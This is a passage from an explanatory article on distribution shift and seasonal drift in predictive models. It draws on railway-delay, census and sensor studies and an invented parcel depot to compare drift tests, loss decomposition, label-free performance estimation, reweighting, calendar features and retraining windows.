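Bao and colleagues scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of delayed connections correctly identified and the same share for punctual ones. A model that gives the same answer for every connection scores 0.5. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, beside the share of month-to-month comparisons in which a KS test found a significant shift.

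| Inputs | Comparisons with a significant shift | Score in the same month | Score in later months | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 84.8% | 0.637 | 0.495 | 0.142 |
| Network structure | 6.9% | 0.639 | 0.593 | 0.046 |
| Operations | 3.3% | 0.644 | 0.558 | 0.086 |
| Traffic weights | 1.4% | 0.673 | 0.583 | 0.090 |
| All four groups | | 0.705 | 0.563 | 0.142 |

The KS tests correctly identify the weather inputs, which drifted most and lost all their predictive value, but they are a poor guide to the other three groups. Traffic weights drifted least often but lost about twice as much accuracy as network structure. Their 1.4% is a single significant comparison out of 71, with D close to 1. It may well be the comparison involving the first month of the record, which has no earlier months from which to calculate recent traffic. If so, that shift came from where the record starts rather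 than from a change on the railway.

Adding weather to the other three groups raised LightGBM's score in the same month from 0.693 to 0.705, but lowered it in later months from 0.600 to 0.563. The other three types of model, including logistic regression, showed the same pattern. *Drift Happens* reports something similar for images and text, where the features that gave the highest accuracy within the training period often changed the most afterwards.

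A support gap could explain the failure of the weather inputs. Soil temperature, for example, varied little between stations in any one month but a lot between seasons. A tree trained in January might predict more delays at stations where the soil is above 4.2 °C. In July the soil is warmer than that at every station, so the tree makes the same prediction for all of them and scores 0.5. This matches LightGBM's median monthly score of 0.500 in later months with weather inputs alone. Bao and colleagues caution that their drift tests do not establish the cause of the loss.

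### How much of the railway models' loss is real?

Because the threshold was fixed, the share of connections counted as delayed varied between about 10% and 90% from month to month. This probably exaggerates the losses in the table, which pools predictions from all months. Suppose that 90% of connections are delayed in one month and 10% in another. A model that always predicts each month's more common outcome scores 0.5 within each month, but 0.9 when the two months are pooled. A model tested in its training month can gain from this effect, while one tested in later months often predicts the outcome that is less common in those months.

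The monthly scores support this explanation. With all inputs, LightGBM's median score was 0.642 in the same month and 0.579 in later months, a drop less than half as large as the pooled one. With network structure alone, the median rose from 0.576 to 0.609. That rise may also be misleading, because a connection appears in the data every month. The later tests may therefore have included connections from the training month, which the models could recognise by their position in the network.

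A second set of runs, with XGBoost, is less vulnerable to both problems because Bao and colleagues separated training and test data by connection and randomly discarded records from the more common class. With all inputs, the pooled score fell from 0.634 to 0.565 and the monthly median from 0.629 to 0.561. A loss of about 0.07 is therefore a better estimate than 0.142. Bao and colleagues also used these runs to try two other definitions of a delayed connection.

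| A connection counts as delayed if | All inputs | Network structure | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 26.29% of its trains are late | 0.634 → 0.565 | 0.584 → 0.556 | 0.573 → 0.501 |
| more than 20% are late | 0.643 → 0.604 | 0.570 → 0.580 | 0.575 → 0.501 |
| it exceeds a threshold specific to the month | 0.646 → 0.556 | 0.577 → 0.546 | 0.577 → 0.500 |

The month-specific threshold keeps the two classes balanced in every month, yet the loss with all inputs grew to 0.090, so swings in the share of delayed connections can't explain all of the loss. However, the threshold itself creates a concept shift. A connection with 25% of its trains late could count as delayed in a month with few delays and punctual in a month with many.

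Bao and colleagues also trained models to predict the share of trains that met a three-minute punctuality standard, which avoids using a threshold to divide connections into two classes. Models that used every group except weather had an average error of 5.3 percentage points in the same month and 9.4 in later months. Always predicting the training average gave errors of 9.4 and 10.6 points. The models' advantage over that rule shrank from 43% to 11%, so the two-class split does not fully explain the loss.

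None of these checks separates seasonal effects from lasting drift. Each later-month score averages over all the gaps between training and testing, so for a model trained in January 2019, the scores on July 2019 and January 2024 count equally. Plotting the scores against the gap would help to tell the two apart, because accuracy would recover after 12 and 24 months if the loss were purely seasonal but keep falling if it came from lasting drift. The pandemic could still blur the result, because it was a one-off break between the first year of data and the later ones.

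Simple rules did much better than the models. Repeating each connection's outcome from the previous month gave an average score of 0.808 over 60 months. The seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the outcome from the same month of the previous year, gave 0.719. The comparison favours these rules because they used each connection's past delays, which the models did not have. The first rule also used data no more than a month old, unless a connection had no recent record. The scores show that connections with many delays tend to keep having them. Last month's outcome predicted delays better than last year's, which suggests that changes over a year outweighed the benefit of matching the season, although neighbouring months are usually similar in season too. Bao and colleagues suggest giving the models past delays as inputs and repeating the comparison under equal conditions.

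### Splitting a loss into its causes

Once outcomes are available, analysts can estimate how much of a loss comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) present a method for this in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. The relation can only be compared at inputs that occur in both periods, so they construct a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs common in both:

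s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) ÷ (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the inputs in the old and new periods. The total change in average loss is then the sum of three steps:

1. Move from the old inputs to the shared ones, keeping the old relation.
2. Change to the new relation, keeping the shared inputs.
3. Move from the shared inputs to the new ones, keeping the new relation.

Suppose the depot tests its spring-trained model on October and December together. The volumes shared by the training and test data are 10,000 to 11,000 parcels a day, which occur on a third of spring days and all October days. In spring, the model's average error is 0.4 points at these volumes and 0.25 points on quieter days. In autumn, inexperienced temporary drivers raise the late share by 1 point at every volume. The average error is then about 1 point in October and 7 points in December.

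| Days and relation | Average error, in points | Change | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring days, spring relation | 0.3 | | |
| Shared volumes, spring relation | 0.4 | +0.1 | More of the harder days already present in spring |
| Shared volumes, autumn relation | 1.0 | +0.6 | Changed relation |
| October and December, autumn relation | 4.0 | +3.0 | Volumes absent from the spring file |

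Most of the loss comes from the support gap. The second step includes the effect of the new drivers only at the shared volumes. The third step includes their effect in December, and would have been 2.8 points without the new drivers.

Cai and colleagues estimate the steps from real data by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If there are equal numbers of each, they weight every old record by the estimated probability that it is new, and every new record by the estimated probability that it is old. Records that the classifier cannot identify as old or new count most. The method needs outcomes from both periods, though possibly fewer than training a new model would.

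Cai and colleagues tested it on US census data, predicting whether people had jobs. In each case, they knew what they had changed.

| Training data and use | More of the harder familiar cases | Changed relation | Rare or unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia without data on education, used in Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| People up to age 25, used for all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to age 25, used for all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

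The figures are percentage points of lost accuracy. In the first case, the method correctly identified a changed relation, and adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. In the third case, giving the existing records different weights raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, although the method had attributed the largest loss to rare or unseen people, which would suggest collecting more data. The division between the first and last columns is therefore a weak guide to what would help, and Cai and colleagues describe it as somewhat arbitrary.

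They also examined a neural network trained to give old and new satellite images similar internal representations. Compared with an ordinary network, it reduced the loss due to changed inputs from 7.4 to 1.7 points but increased the loss due to a changed relation from zero to 5.3 points, so the total barely improved. A drift test on this network's representation could have detected much less shift, although nearly all of the harm remained.

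The method's main limitation for short sampling windows is that it is invalid if the two periods have no inputs in common. The depot can use it to compare spring with the whole following year, but not with December alone. A result for the whole year may also hide large differences between parts of the year. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends this kind of analysis by testing whether any subgroup has lost a lot of accuracy and which shifted variables could explain the loss.

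### Estimating harm without outcomes

When outcomes are missing, some methods estimate the model's loss using the new inputs and older records with known outcomes. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) points out that this requires an assumption about the type of shift.

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. It gives each old record the weight q(x)/p(x), so that the old inputs resemble the new ones, and then calculates the model's weighted average error. For October, the depot would count only April's busier days and estimate an error of 0.4 points. This estimate would be correct without the temporary drivers but too low with them. The method can't estimate the error for December, because no spring day has a similar volume.

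Optimal transport instead assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not. It matches new records with similar old ones and uses the old outcomes as estimates of the new ones. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) uses this approach to estimate which inputs contribute most to a loss of performance.

Leest and colleagues compared the two methods on data from a music-streaming service, where a model predicted which customers would cancel. In one simulation, customers listened less. In another, a software fault recorded zero activity for a random half of customers. Both changes reduced the recorded activity, but only the first increased cancellations. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cancellations and false alarms.

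| What changed | Assuming no loss | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software recorded too little listening | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held, but otherwise its estimate was worse than assuming that the model had lost no accuracy. When both changes occurred together, neither method did better than assuming no loss. A depot could have the same problem if a faulty scanner missed half the parcels, because a December day with 16,000 parcels would then look like a spring day with 8,000.

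Leest and colleagues therefore propose tracking faults in the software that prepares the data, reproducing them on old records with known outcomes, and reweighting those records to account for changes in the population. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments. However, the faults were simulated, and the method can only reproduce faults that engineers have the tools to observe.

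Other methods use the model's own outputs. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old records above it equals the model's known accuracy. The share of new records above that threshold is their estimate of the model's accuracy on the new records. In their tests, mostly on images, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

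| Method | Assumption | Problem for the depot in December |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | The relation is unchanged, and the old data contain every new kind of input | No spring day has a similar volume |
| Label-shift estimation | The inputs seen for each outcome are unchanged | Late parcels now travel on much busier days |
| Confidence threshold | Confidence is as good a guide to accuracy as before | The model is as confident as in spring |
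| Disagreement between models | Models that agree on old data will disagree where they are wrong | A straight line and a tree both predict 2% |

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a version of the second method, but tests it only on two standard image collections. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes disagreement as a competitive alternative to drift tests, but notes that existing versions offer no guarantee against false alarms when a shift is harmless.

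All four methods therefore fail for the depot in December, and the last two would wrongly suggest that the model is still accurate. But the depot learns within days which parcels were late. In a sample of 1,000 parcels, a 2% late share would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points if each parcel's lateness were independent of the others', so even the quietest December day, with 4% late, would stand out. Because parcels on the same day are not independent, the analysts should wait for several days of outcomes before drawing a conclusion.

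### When a period is harder to predict

A model can also lose accuracy because the new period is harder for any model to predict. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, measure this by comparing the old model with one trained on the target period. If A(t, u) is the accuracy in period u of a model trained in period t, the ratio is

A(t, u) ÷ A(u, u)

A value of 1 means that a model trained on the new period would do no better. Iovine and colleagues also calculated a version that averages accuracy over several future periods. They applied it to models that identified students' gender from American high-school yearbook photographs taken from 1930 to 2013. Around 1970, one model's accuracy was about 99% in its own period but 77% in later years. Its score on the averaged ratio was about 90%, which implies that models trained on those later years would have reached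 about 86%. Roughly 13 points of the 22-point drop therefore came from harder photographs and 9 from outdated training.

The result depends on the measure of error. Suppose the depot's model labels every parcel "on time". It is right for 98% of parcels in spring and 92% on an average day in December. If nothing identifies which parcels will be late, a model trained on December can't do better, so the ratio is 1 and the entire drop in accuracy comes from December being harder to predict. But the manager plans staffing from the predicted late share, which is 6 points too low, and a model trained on December would correct most of that error.

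The ratio can also be higher for a model that learns poorly in every period. In Iovine and colleagues' test on satellite images, the method with the highest ratio reached 80% of the accuracy of its retrained versions, compared with 76% for ordinary fine-tuning. But fine-tuning was slightly more accurate in later years, at 27.1% against 26.8%. Analysts can also calculate the ratio only afterwards, because it requires outcomes from every period.

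Bao and colleagues' railway study allows a similar comparison because it pairs the score of a model trained in each test month with the average score of models trained earlier. In the XGBoost runs separated by connection, the median scores with all inputs were 0.629 for models trained in the test month and 0.561 for earlier models, a ratio of 89%. With weather alone, the medians were 0.571 and 0.500, a ratio of 88%, although a score of 0.500 is no better than guessing. Subtracting 0.5 from each score before dividing lowers the ratios to 47% for all inputs and zero for weather alone.

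## What can be done when the data cover only part of the cycle?

In April, the invented depot's analysts have records for 89 days, none with more than 11,000 parcels, and their manager wants a forecast for December. They have four options, which have different requirements and can fail in different ways: collect different data, use data from elsewhere, correct the data they have, or limit how the depot uses the model.

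| Remedy | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sample throughout the year | Access to the process in every season | The forecast is due before the next peak |
| Borrow a longer series | A related series that covers the cycle | The relation between the two series changes with the season |
| Reweight the records | The mix of inputs expected in use | Some of those inputs are absent from the file |
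| Correct the outcome frequency | The new frequency and accurate probabilities | Late parcels differ from earlier late parcels |
| Add calendar features | More than one cycle of data | The file covers only part of a cycle |
| Build in known structure | Knowledge of how the process works | The assumed rule or its numbers are wrong |
| Restrict use | A record of what the training data covered | The relation changes inside the covered range |

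### Spreading the same effort over the year

Suppose the depot can collect only 13 weeks of detailed records. The average of a continuous 13-week block can miss the annual average by about 90% of the seasonal amplitude. If the analysts instead record one week in every four, a regular yearly wave cancels out of the average almost completely, because the weeks are evenly spaced around the cycle. This schedule also covers seven to ten days in December.

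In *The round robin site assessment method*, Lackner, Rogers and Manwell (2008) tested a plan in which a wind developer moves one portable measuring device between several sites, so that each site is measured for short periods spread over a year. When the measurements totalled less than a year, spreading them out gave more accurate long-term estimates than measuring continuously, and these estimates compared favourably with those from a full year of measurement. The developer still has to wait a year, but can assess several sites in that time.

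When some months vary more than others, sampling more days from the variable months estimates the annual average more efficiently than equal spacing. For a fixed total number of days, the best number to sample in month k is proportional to πₖσₖ, where πₖ is the month's share of the year and σₖ is the standard deviation between its days. At the depot, the late share varies by about 0.5 percentage points between ordinary days but about 2.4 points between December days, so the analysts should sample about 27 of their 91 days from December. They must then weight each month by its share of the year, or the extra December days will make the annual late share look too high.

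If the process depends on a few measurable conditions, a short sampling period may be enough. Levy Zamora, Buehler and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying optimal co-location calibration periods for low-cost sensors*, placed cheap air-pollution sensors beside accurate instruments in Baltimore for about a year. They fitted calibration equations to randomly chosen periods of 1 to 180 days and tested them on the remaining days. For each condition, they measured coverage as the share of its yearly range that the calibration period spanned.

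They compared two one-week calibrations of a sensor for fine particles, which averaged 8.3 micrograms per cubic metre over the year.

| | Accurate week | Inaccurate week |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error over the rest of the year (micrograms per cubic metre) | 3.1 | 19.5 |
| Coverage of particle concentrations | 85% | 60% |
| Coverage of humidity | 94% | 57% |
| Temperatures | 2 to 12 °C | 21 to 30 °C |

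The temperature ranges were almost equally wide, so their width cannot explain the difference. About 22% of one-week periods gave an error below 4 and a correlation above 0.6, whereas a user who started on an arbitrary date needed 108 days to be sure of both. Choosing a good week therefore saves a lot of time, but only if the user knows which conditions matter and those conditions vary enough within a week. For the depot's late parcels, no week between January and October would be suitable, because volume never exceeds 12,000 in those months.

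### Borrowing a longer series

A related series can supply the missing part of the cycle, as in measure-correlate-predict, provided that its relation to the short record holds in every season. Suppose a second depot handles twice as many parcels as the first throughout the spring and averaged 34,000 a day last December. The analysts would predict a December average of 17,000 a day for the first depot. But the second depot has more customers in online retail and a sharper Christmas peak, and the true figure for the first is 15,000. Even with the correct rule for lateness, the analysts would predict a late share of 12%, when the true share is 8%.

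The analysts can't detect this error from the spring data alone, but a single figure from the missing season can reveal it. If the depot's invoices show that it delivered 465,000 parcels last December, the daily average was 15,000. Such totals contain no daily detail, but the analysts can combine them with a short detailed record.

Singh and colleagues evaluated this combination for three commercial buildings. A year of utility bills supplied the annual pattern of energy use, and a few weeks of monitoring supplied the effects of operating schedules. About one month of monitoring, at any time of year, was enough, and the combination predicted daily use significantly better than the bills alone. The tests on Texas buildings showed that the choice of month can matter a great deal without bills.

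The US wind results showed that a correction fitted to an unsuitable month can be worse than none. For mean wind speed, Sheridan and colleagues needed four months of measurements before a correction did no harm even when fitted to the worst period. A developer can reduce the risk by first checking how well the site's wind correlates with the reference. The benefit also varied by region. One month of data cut the median error from 20% to 3–4% in the Southern Plains, but only from 28% to 14–16% at two sites in Alaska.

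A high correlation is not enough, though, because a reference can follow the site closely from hour to hour and still exaggerate its seasonal swing, as all six reanalyses did in the tests by Basse and colleagues.

### Reweighting the records

If analysts know which inputs to expect, for instance from customers' bookings, but have no outcomes for them, they can weight each training record by q(x) ÷ p(x), the ratio of the input's frequency in use to its frequency in the training file. With these importance weights, the average loss on the training records becomes an unbiased estimate of the loss in use, as *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes. Weighting helps most when the model is too simple for the data. For example, a straight line can't fit a curve everywhere, but the weights make it fit best where most future cases lie. A model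 that already has the right form gains little from weighting and loses some precision.

For the invented depot, the weights for a full year are as follows.

| Parcels a day | Share of days in the spring file | Share of days in the year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 to 9,000 | 33% | 23% | 0.7 |
| 9,000 to 10,000 | 33% | 30% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 to 11,000 | 33% | 30% | 0.9 |
| 11,000 to 12,000 | 0% | 8% | none: no records |
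| 13,000 to 17,000 | 0% | 8% | none: no records |

The weights average 0.83 instead of 1 because the data omit November and December, which make up 0.17 of the year. Many programs rescale weights to average 1, which removes this sign that months are missing.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the weighted loss is lower than the true loss when a model is used on kinds of cases missing from its training data, if every case has a loss above zero. Apart from daily scatter, the spring-trained depot model has a weighted error of zero, but its true error averages 0.5 points over the year, all of it from December.

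Weights are also unreliable where the file has only a few relevant records. Suppose that one day in a 90-day spring file had been a surge of 15,000 parcels and had to represent all of December. Its weight would be 7.5, compared with about 0.93 for each other day. Analysts often summarise the cost of uneven weights by the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

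This gives 61 days out of 90, which looks acceptable. But everything the model learns about December still comes from one day.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a compromise by Shimodaira, who raised the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the surge day's weight falls from 7.5 to 2.7. The model then depends less on that day but no longer represents the full year. The survey also covers importance-weighted cross-validation, which applies the weights to validation errors. In *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023), Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu weight both the old and the new records, which increases the effective sample size. None of these methods can supply the late share at volumes the depot has never recorded.

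Fang and colleagues' extension can handle conditions missing from the training data, but it needs some new records with outcomes. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training data and separates the new records inside it from those outside. The method uses the records inside to weight the old data and adds those outside directly to the training set.

In one artificial test, the training data came from two of four squares, and the researchers added one new record from each square. Ordinary weighting failed completely in one of the test's two versions, while the extension performed well in both. The depot could get its new records from the first week of December. The improvement at high volumes would come from those records, not from the weights.

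### Correcting the outcome frequency

A classifier trained in spring, when 2% of parcels are late, produces scores that reflect that frequency. If late parcels become more common but have the same characteristics as before, the analysts can correct the scores without retraining. It is easiest to use odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. Bayes' rule gives

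odds of lateness given x = [P(x | late) ÷ P(x | on time)] × [P(late) ÷ P(on time)]

In label shift, the first bracket stays the same and only the second changes. If the late share rises from π to π′, the correction is therefore

new odds = old odds × [π′ ÷ (1 − π′)] ÷ [π ÷ (1 − π)]

A score of 0.10 has odds of 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111. When the late share rises from 2% to 8%, the overall odds of lateness rise from 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204 to 0.08 ÷ 0.92 = 0.0870, a factor of 4.26. Multiplying the score's odds by this factor gives 0.111 × 4.26 = 0.473, so the corrected score is 0.473 ÷ 1.473 = 0.32.

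This method would suit a model that diagnoses influenza, if patients have the same symptoms in January as in July. The original scores must be accurate probabilities, because any error in them carries over to the new scores.

The assumption does not hold at the depot. Suppose the parcels with a score of 0.10 are those for remote addresses. In December the overloaded sorting line delays parcels regardless of destination. To raise the overall late share from 2% to 8%, it must delay about 6.1% of the parcels that would otherwise be on time. The true risk for remote parcels is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.061 = 0.155, about half the corrected score. A much larger share of late parcels now goes to ordinary addresses, so P(x | late) has changed.

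For the model that uses only volume, the correction raises every December prediction from 2% to 8%. The average is then right, but the model still predicts 8% both for a day with 13,000 parcels, when 4% are late, and for a day with 17,000, when 12% are late. The analysts also need to know the 8% in advance. They could take it from an earlier December but could not estimate it from this model's outputs, which are the same in both seasons.

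### Giving the model the date

If lateness or volume follows the calendar, the date seems an obvious input. But a month number places December (12) and January (1) at opposite ends of a scale, although they are neighbours. Fourier features avoid this by placing dates on a circle:

sin(2πkt ÷ T) and cos(2πkt ÷ T), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

Here t is the time and T is the period. The pair with k = 1 describes one smooth rise and fall per cycle, and higher values of k allow narrower peaks. A peak that lasts a month, like the depot's, needs pairs up to about k = 6, whose waves last two months.

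Cai and Ye tested several ways of giving the date to three neural networks on the eight TabReD datasets. Their Fourier features had yearly, monthly, weekly and daily periods, and the networks learned how to combine them. The table shows the change in performance compared with leaving out the date.

| Form of the date | Plain network | Network with special number encoding | Network that looks up similar records | Average |
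|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | −0.04% | −0.06% | −0.04% | −0.05% |
| Year, month, day, hour, minute and second | −0.70% | −0.15% | −0.32% | −0.39% |
| Learned encoding without preset periods | +0.70% | +0.01% | +0.02% | +0.25% |
| Fourier features | +1.31% | +0.01% | +0.30% | +0.54% |

The average gain of 0.54% is small, and about four-fifths of it comes from the plain network. Cai and Ye suggest that networks with their own encoding of numbers are less compatible with the new features. The plain date parts made all three networks worse, possibly because a later test period can contain years and months that are missing from the training data.

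A calendar feature can't make up for a season missing from the training data. Suppose the depot's volume rises steadily from 8,000 parcels a day at the start of February to 11,000 at the end of April, and the analysts fit a constant and the yearly pair with k = 1. The best-fitting wave passes through 9,500 in mid-March with an amplitude of about 2,030, and it matches the February to April volumes to within 65 parcels a day. But it peaks in mid-June and falls to its lowest point, about 7,470 parcels a day, in mid-December, even though December is the depot's busiest month.

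With one complete year of data, the model can learn that volume was high last December, but it needs at least part of a second cycle to separate the seasonal effect from growth and one-off events.

PAMod, a forecasting method by Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), learns a separate adjustment for each phase of the cycle. It first rescales each stretch of recent data by its own mean and standard deviation. It then adjusts the forecast using the current phase's entries in two learned tables, one for shifts in the average and one for changes in the spread. The method assumes that data from the same phase have the same distribution in every cycle.

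On 12 standard datasets, PAMod had the lowest error in 19 of 24 comparisons with nine other models. Zhou and colleagues also tested PAMod with parts removed or replaced, using the shortest-term part of that evaluation on most datasets.

| Version | Mean squared error, averaged over 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.210 |
| A fixed sine function of the phase instead of the learned tables | 0.221 |
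| No information about the phase | 0.289 |

The fixed sine function achieved about 86% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from giving the model the phase in any form. Adding PAMod to four other models reduced their squared error by 2.5–41.8% on two datasets.

These results are good for short cycles. Zhou and colleagues varied the cycle length and found that a week worked best for hourly electricity data, but they do not report a test with a yearly cycle. With daily data and a yearly cycle, the tables would need 365 entries, and the depot's spring file would leave 276 of them untrained.

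The rescaling step can also make predictions worse. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, found that it greatly reduced errors on electricity data but increased them on road traffic, compared with using one fixed scale for all the data. They note that it does not correct for changes in how past values relate to future ones, and that it can discard useful information about the level of a series. For the depot, an ordinary week averaging 9,500 parcels a day and a December week averaging 15,000 could look the same after rescaling, even though only the December week has many late parcels.

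### Building in what people already know

The depot's engineers may know that the sorting line and the vans can handle 12,000 parcels a day, although the file contains no day that busy. The analysts can put this limit into the model:

late share = 2% + b × (parcels above 12,000 ÷ 500)

On days with fewer than 12,000 parcels, the second term is zero. We can therefore get the 2% from the spring file, but not b, the extra percentage points of lateness for each 500 parcels over the limit. That number has to come from elsewhere, such as another depot with similar equipment or a trial in which the depot runs the line above its limit.

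Without such evidence, the analysts could assume that every parcel above the limit is late. On a day with 15,000 parcels, the 3,000 above the limit (20%) would then be late, along with 2% of the rest, for a total of 21.6%. This estimate is far above the true 8%, even though it leaves out any backlog from previous days. It is a poor basis for a budget, but it shows the manager that the model's 2% may be much too low.

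Errors in the limit also affect the prediction. With the correct b of 1 point, a limit of 13,000 instead of 12,000 would lower the prediction for an average December day from 8% to 6%. The analysts should therefore give the manager a range of predictions based on plausible values for both b and the limit.

Weaker assumptions are less likely to be wrong, but they also constrain the model less. Requiring predictions to stay between 0% and 100% would stop the December-trained line from predicting negative late shares. The analysts could also require that the predicted late share never fall as volume rises, but this wouldn't improve the spring-trained tree's December forecast, because the tree already meets that condition by predicting 2% at every volume.

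### Limiting where the model applies

When none of these remedies is available, the depot can use the model only for conditions like those in the training data. A simple program could compare each day's planned volume with the range of 8,000 to 11,000 parcels and pass any day outside it to a human planner. The planner would then handle every day in November and December, about a sixth of the year. This is unnecessary in November, when the late share is still 2%, but the analysts can't know that from the spring file.

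Separate limits for each variable can miss unusual combinations. In the spring file, days with about 8,000 parcels are around 3 °C, and days with about 11,000 are around 9 °C. A day with 8,000 parcels at 9 °C passes both range checks, although the file contains nothing like it. The one-class method that Fang and colleagues use can detect such a day. They point out that an ordinary two-sample test can show that the distribution has changed but not whether the new data lie outside the old range, so it can't replace the one-class method.

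Refusing to predict is useful only if someone can make a better decision without the prediction. For December, the planner might start from last year's late share and the customers' bookings, and hire enough drivers for the worst plausible case. A range check also can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome when the inputs stay within the training range, as in a March with too few drivers.

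The limits should also appear in the model's documentation, where people who did not build it can find them. For the depot, the documentation could record that the training data cover February to April and 8,000 to 11,000 parcels a day, that no test includes November or December, and that a named person or team plans the days outside that range. Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend evaluating models separately by season, so the documentation can give each season a row and leave it empty if there is no result. They also advise restricting or suspending automated decisions after an abrupt change until the model is safe to use again. If the late share is still 2% in November, the analysts can raise the limit to 12,000 parcels, but December's volumes will still be outside it.

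## Does frequent retraining solve the problem?

Instead of restricting the model, the invented depot could retrain it often enough to always reflect recent conditions. Suppose the analysts refit the late-share model on the first of every month, using the last three months of records. The December model is then trained on September to November, so it still predicts 2% late instead of 8%, the same error as with no retraining. The January to March models include December in their training data, but volume stays below 10,000 in those months. From April, the training data no longer includes December.

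Daily retraining would help within December, once the training data included a few busy days, but not a manager who has to hire the drivers in September.

### Lag and damping in a moving window

The simplest model that adapts to recent data predicts the average of the last L days. Suppose volume follows a yearly wave around its mean, A sin(2πt ÷ 365), where A is the amplitude and t is the day. Integrating the wave from t − L to t and dividing by L gives the moving average:

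A · D · sin(2π(t − L/2) ÷ 365), where D = sin(πL/365) ÷ (πL/365)

This is also a yearly wave, but it differs from the original in two ways. It lags by L/2 days, because that is the average age of the records in the window. It is also damped, because D is less than 1. The difference between two waves with the same period is another such wave, and the amplitude of that wave is the largest error:

A√(1 + D² − 2D cos(πL/365))

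For short windows, D is close to 1 and nearly all of the error comes from the lag. Each extra day in the window then adds about 0.9% of the amplitude to the error.

The formula assumes that the analysts update the average every day. If the newest record is h days old when they use the prediction, the lag grows to L/2 + h, and the cosine becomes cos(2π(L/2 + h) ÷ 365).

| Window | Lag | Amplitude that remains | Largest error, updated daily | Largest error, newest record 30 days old |
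|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 99% | 26% | 75% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90% | 72% | 115% |
| 180 days | 90 days | 65% | 118% | 142% |
| 365 days | no wave left | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Errors are given as percentages of the seasonal amplitude. A model trained on a full year of data predicts the annual average every day, so its error at the peak and the trough is 100%. Windows of about six to ten months do worse, with a maximum error of 126% at around eight months, because the seasonal pattern left after averaging lags so far behind that it often puts the prediction on the wrong side of the annual average. With monthly retraining on a 30-day window, the delay before the next update adds more error than the length of the window.

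The depot's peak is sharper than a sine wave. On 1 December, the forecast based on the average of the last three months is 10,500 parcels a day, which is 4,500 below the December average. On 1 January, it is about 12,300, which is 3,800 above the January average, because the last three months now include the December peak.

A model of how lateness depends on volume does not lag in this way if its training window includes volumes like those it will be used on. For a model trained just before December, the window needs to be about a year long, because an 11-month window ending on 30 November starts on 1 January and misses the previous December.

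### Recent data or full history

A short window has advantages when change is permanent. Suppose daily volume follows a yearly wave with an amplitude of 3,000 parcels and also grows steadily by 600 parcels a day each year. Then a new customer permanently adds 1,500 parcels a day. These are the largest errors of three simple forecasts, ignoring daily scatter.

| Forecast | Before the new customer | On the customer's first day | From 30 days later |
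|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 30 days | about 800 | about 2,300 | about 800 |
| Same day last year | 600 | 2,100 | 2,100, until a year has passed |
| Same day last year, plus the change from last year over the last 30 days | 0 | 1,500 | 0 |

The 30-day average is more accurate than last year's value once the lasting change since last year exceeds the average's seasonal error. That error is about 800 parcels with daily updates. With monthly updates it is about 2,300, so last year's value would still be slightly more accurate even after the new customer arrives.

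The third forecast takes the shape of the season from the long record and the level from the recent one. But on the anniversary of the customer's arrival, last year's value and the measured change from last year both include the extra 1,500 parcels, so the forecast is 1,500 too high and takes 30 days to recover. Adding 1,500 parcels to the older volumes prevents this, as it does for a season-matched reference. Daily scatter would also affect the third forecast most, because it combines the most sources of noise.

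Conditions other than seasons can also return. *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023) describes training on a sliding window of the most recent apps and warns that the behaviour of discarded apps may reappear later. If some types of app are rare in the window, the model can also end up ignoring them.

Recent data worked better in the Dutch railway study, perhaps because the record included the pandemic, which could make the previous year a poor guide.

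### Three studies of IT operations

*Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of retraining the models that companies use to monitor their computers. The models had to flag unusual points in 67 series of Yahoo internet traffic and 17 series of measurements from Amazon servers. The researchers trained the models on the first half of each series, then either left them unchanged, retrained them on the full history or retrained them on a sliding window of fixed length. They retrained weekly on the Yahoo data and daily on the Amazon data.

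| Detector and data | Never retrained | Full history | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, Yahoo | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Autoencoder, Amazon | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Spectral residual, Yahoo | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

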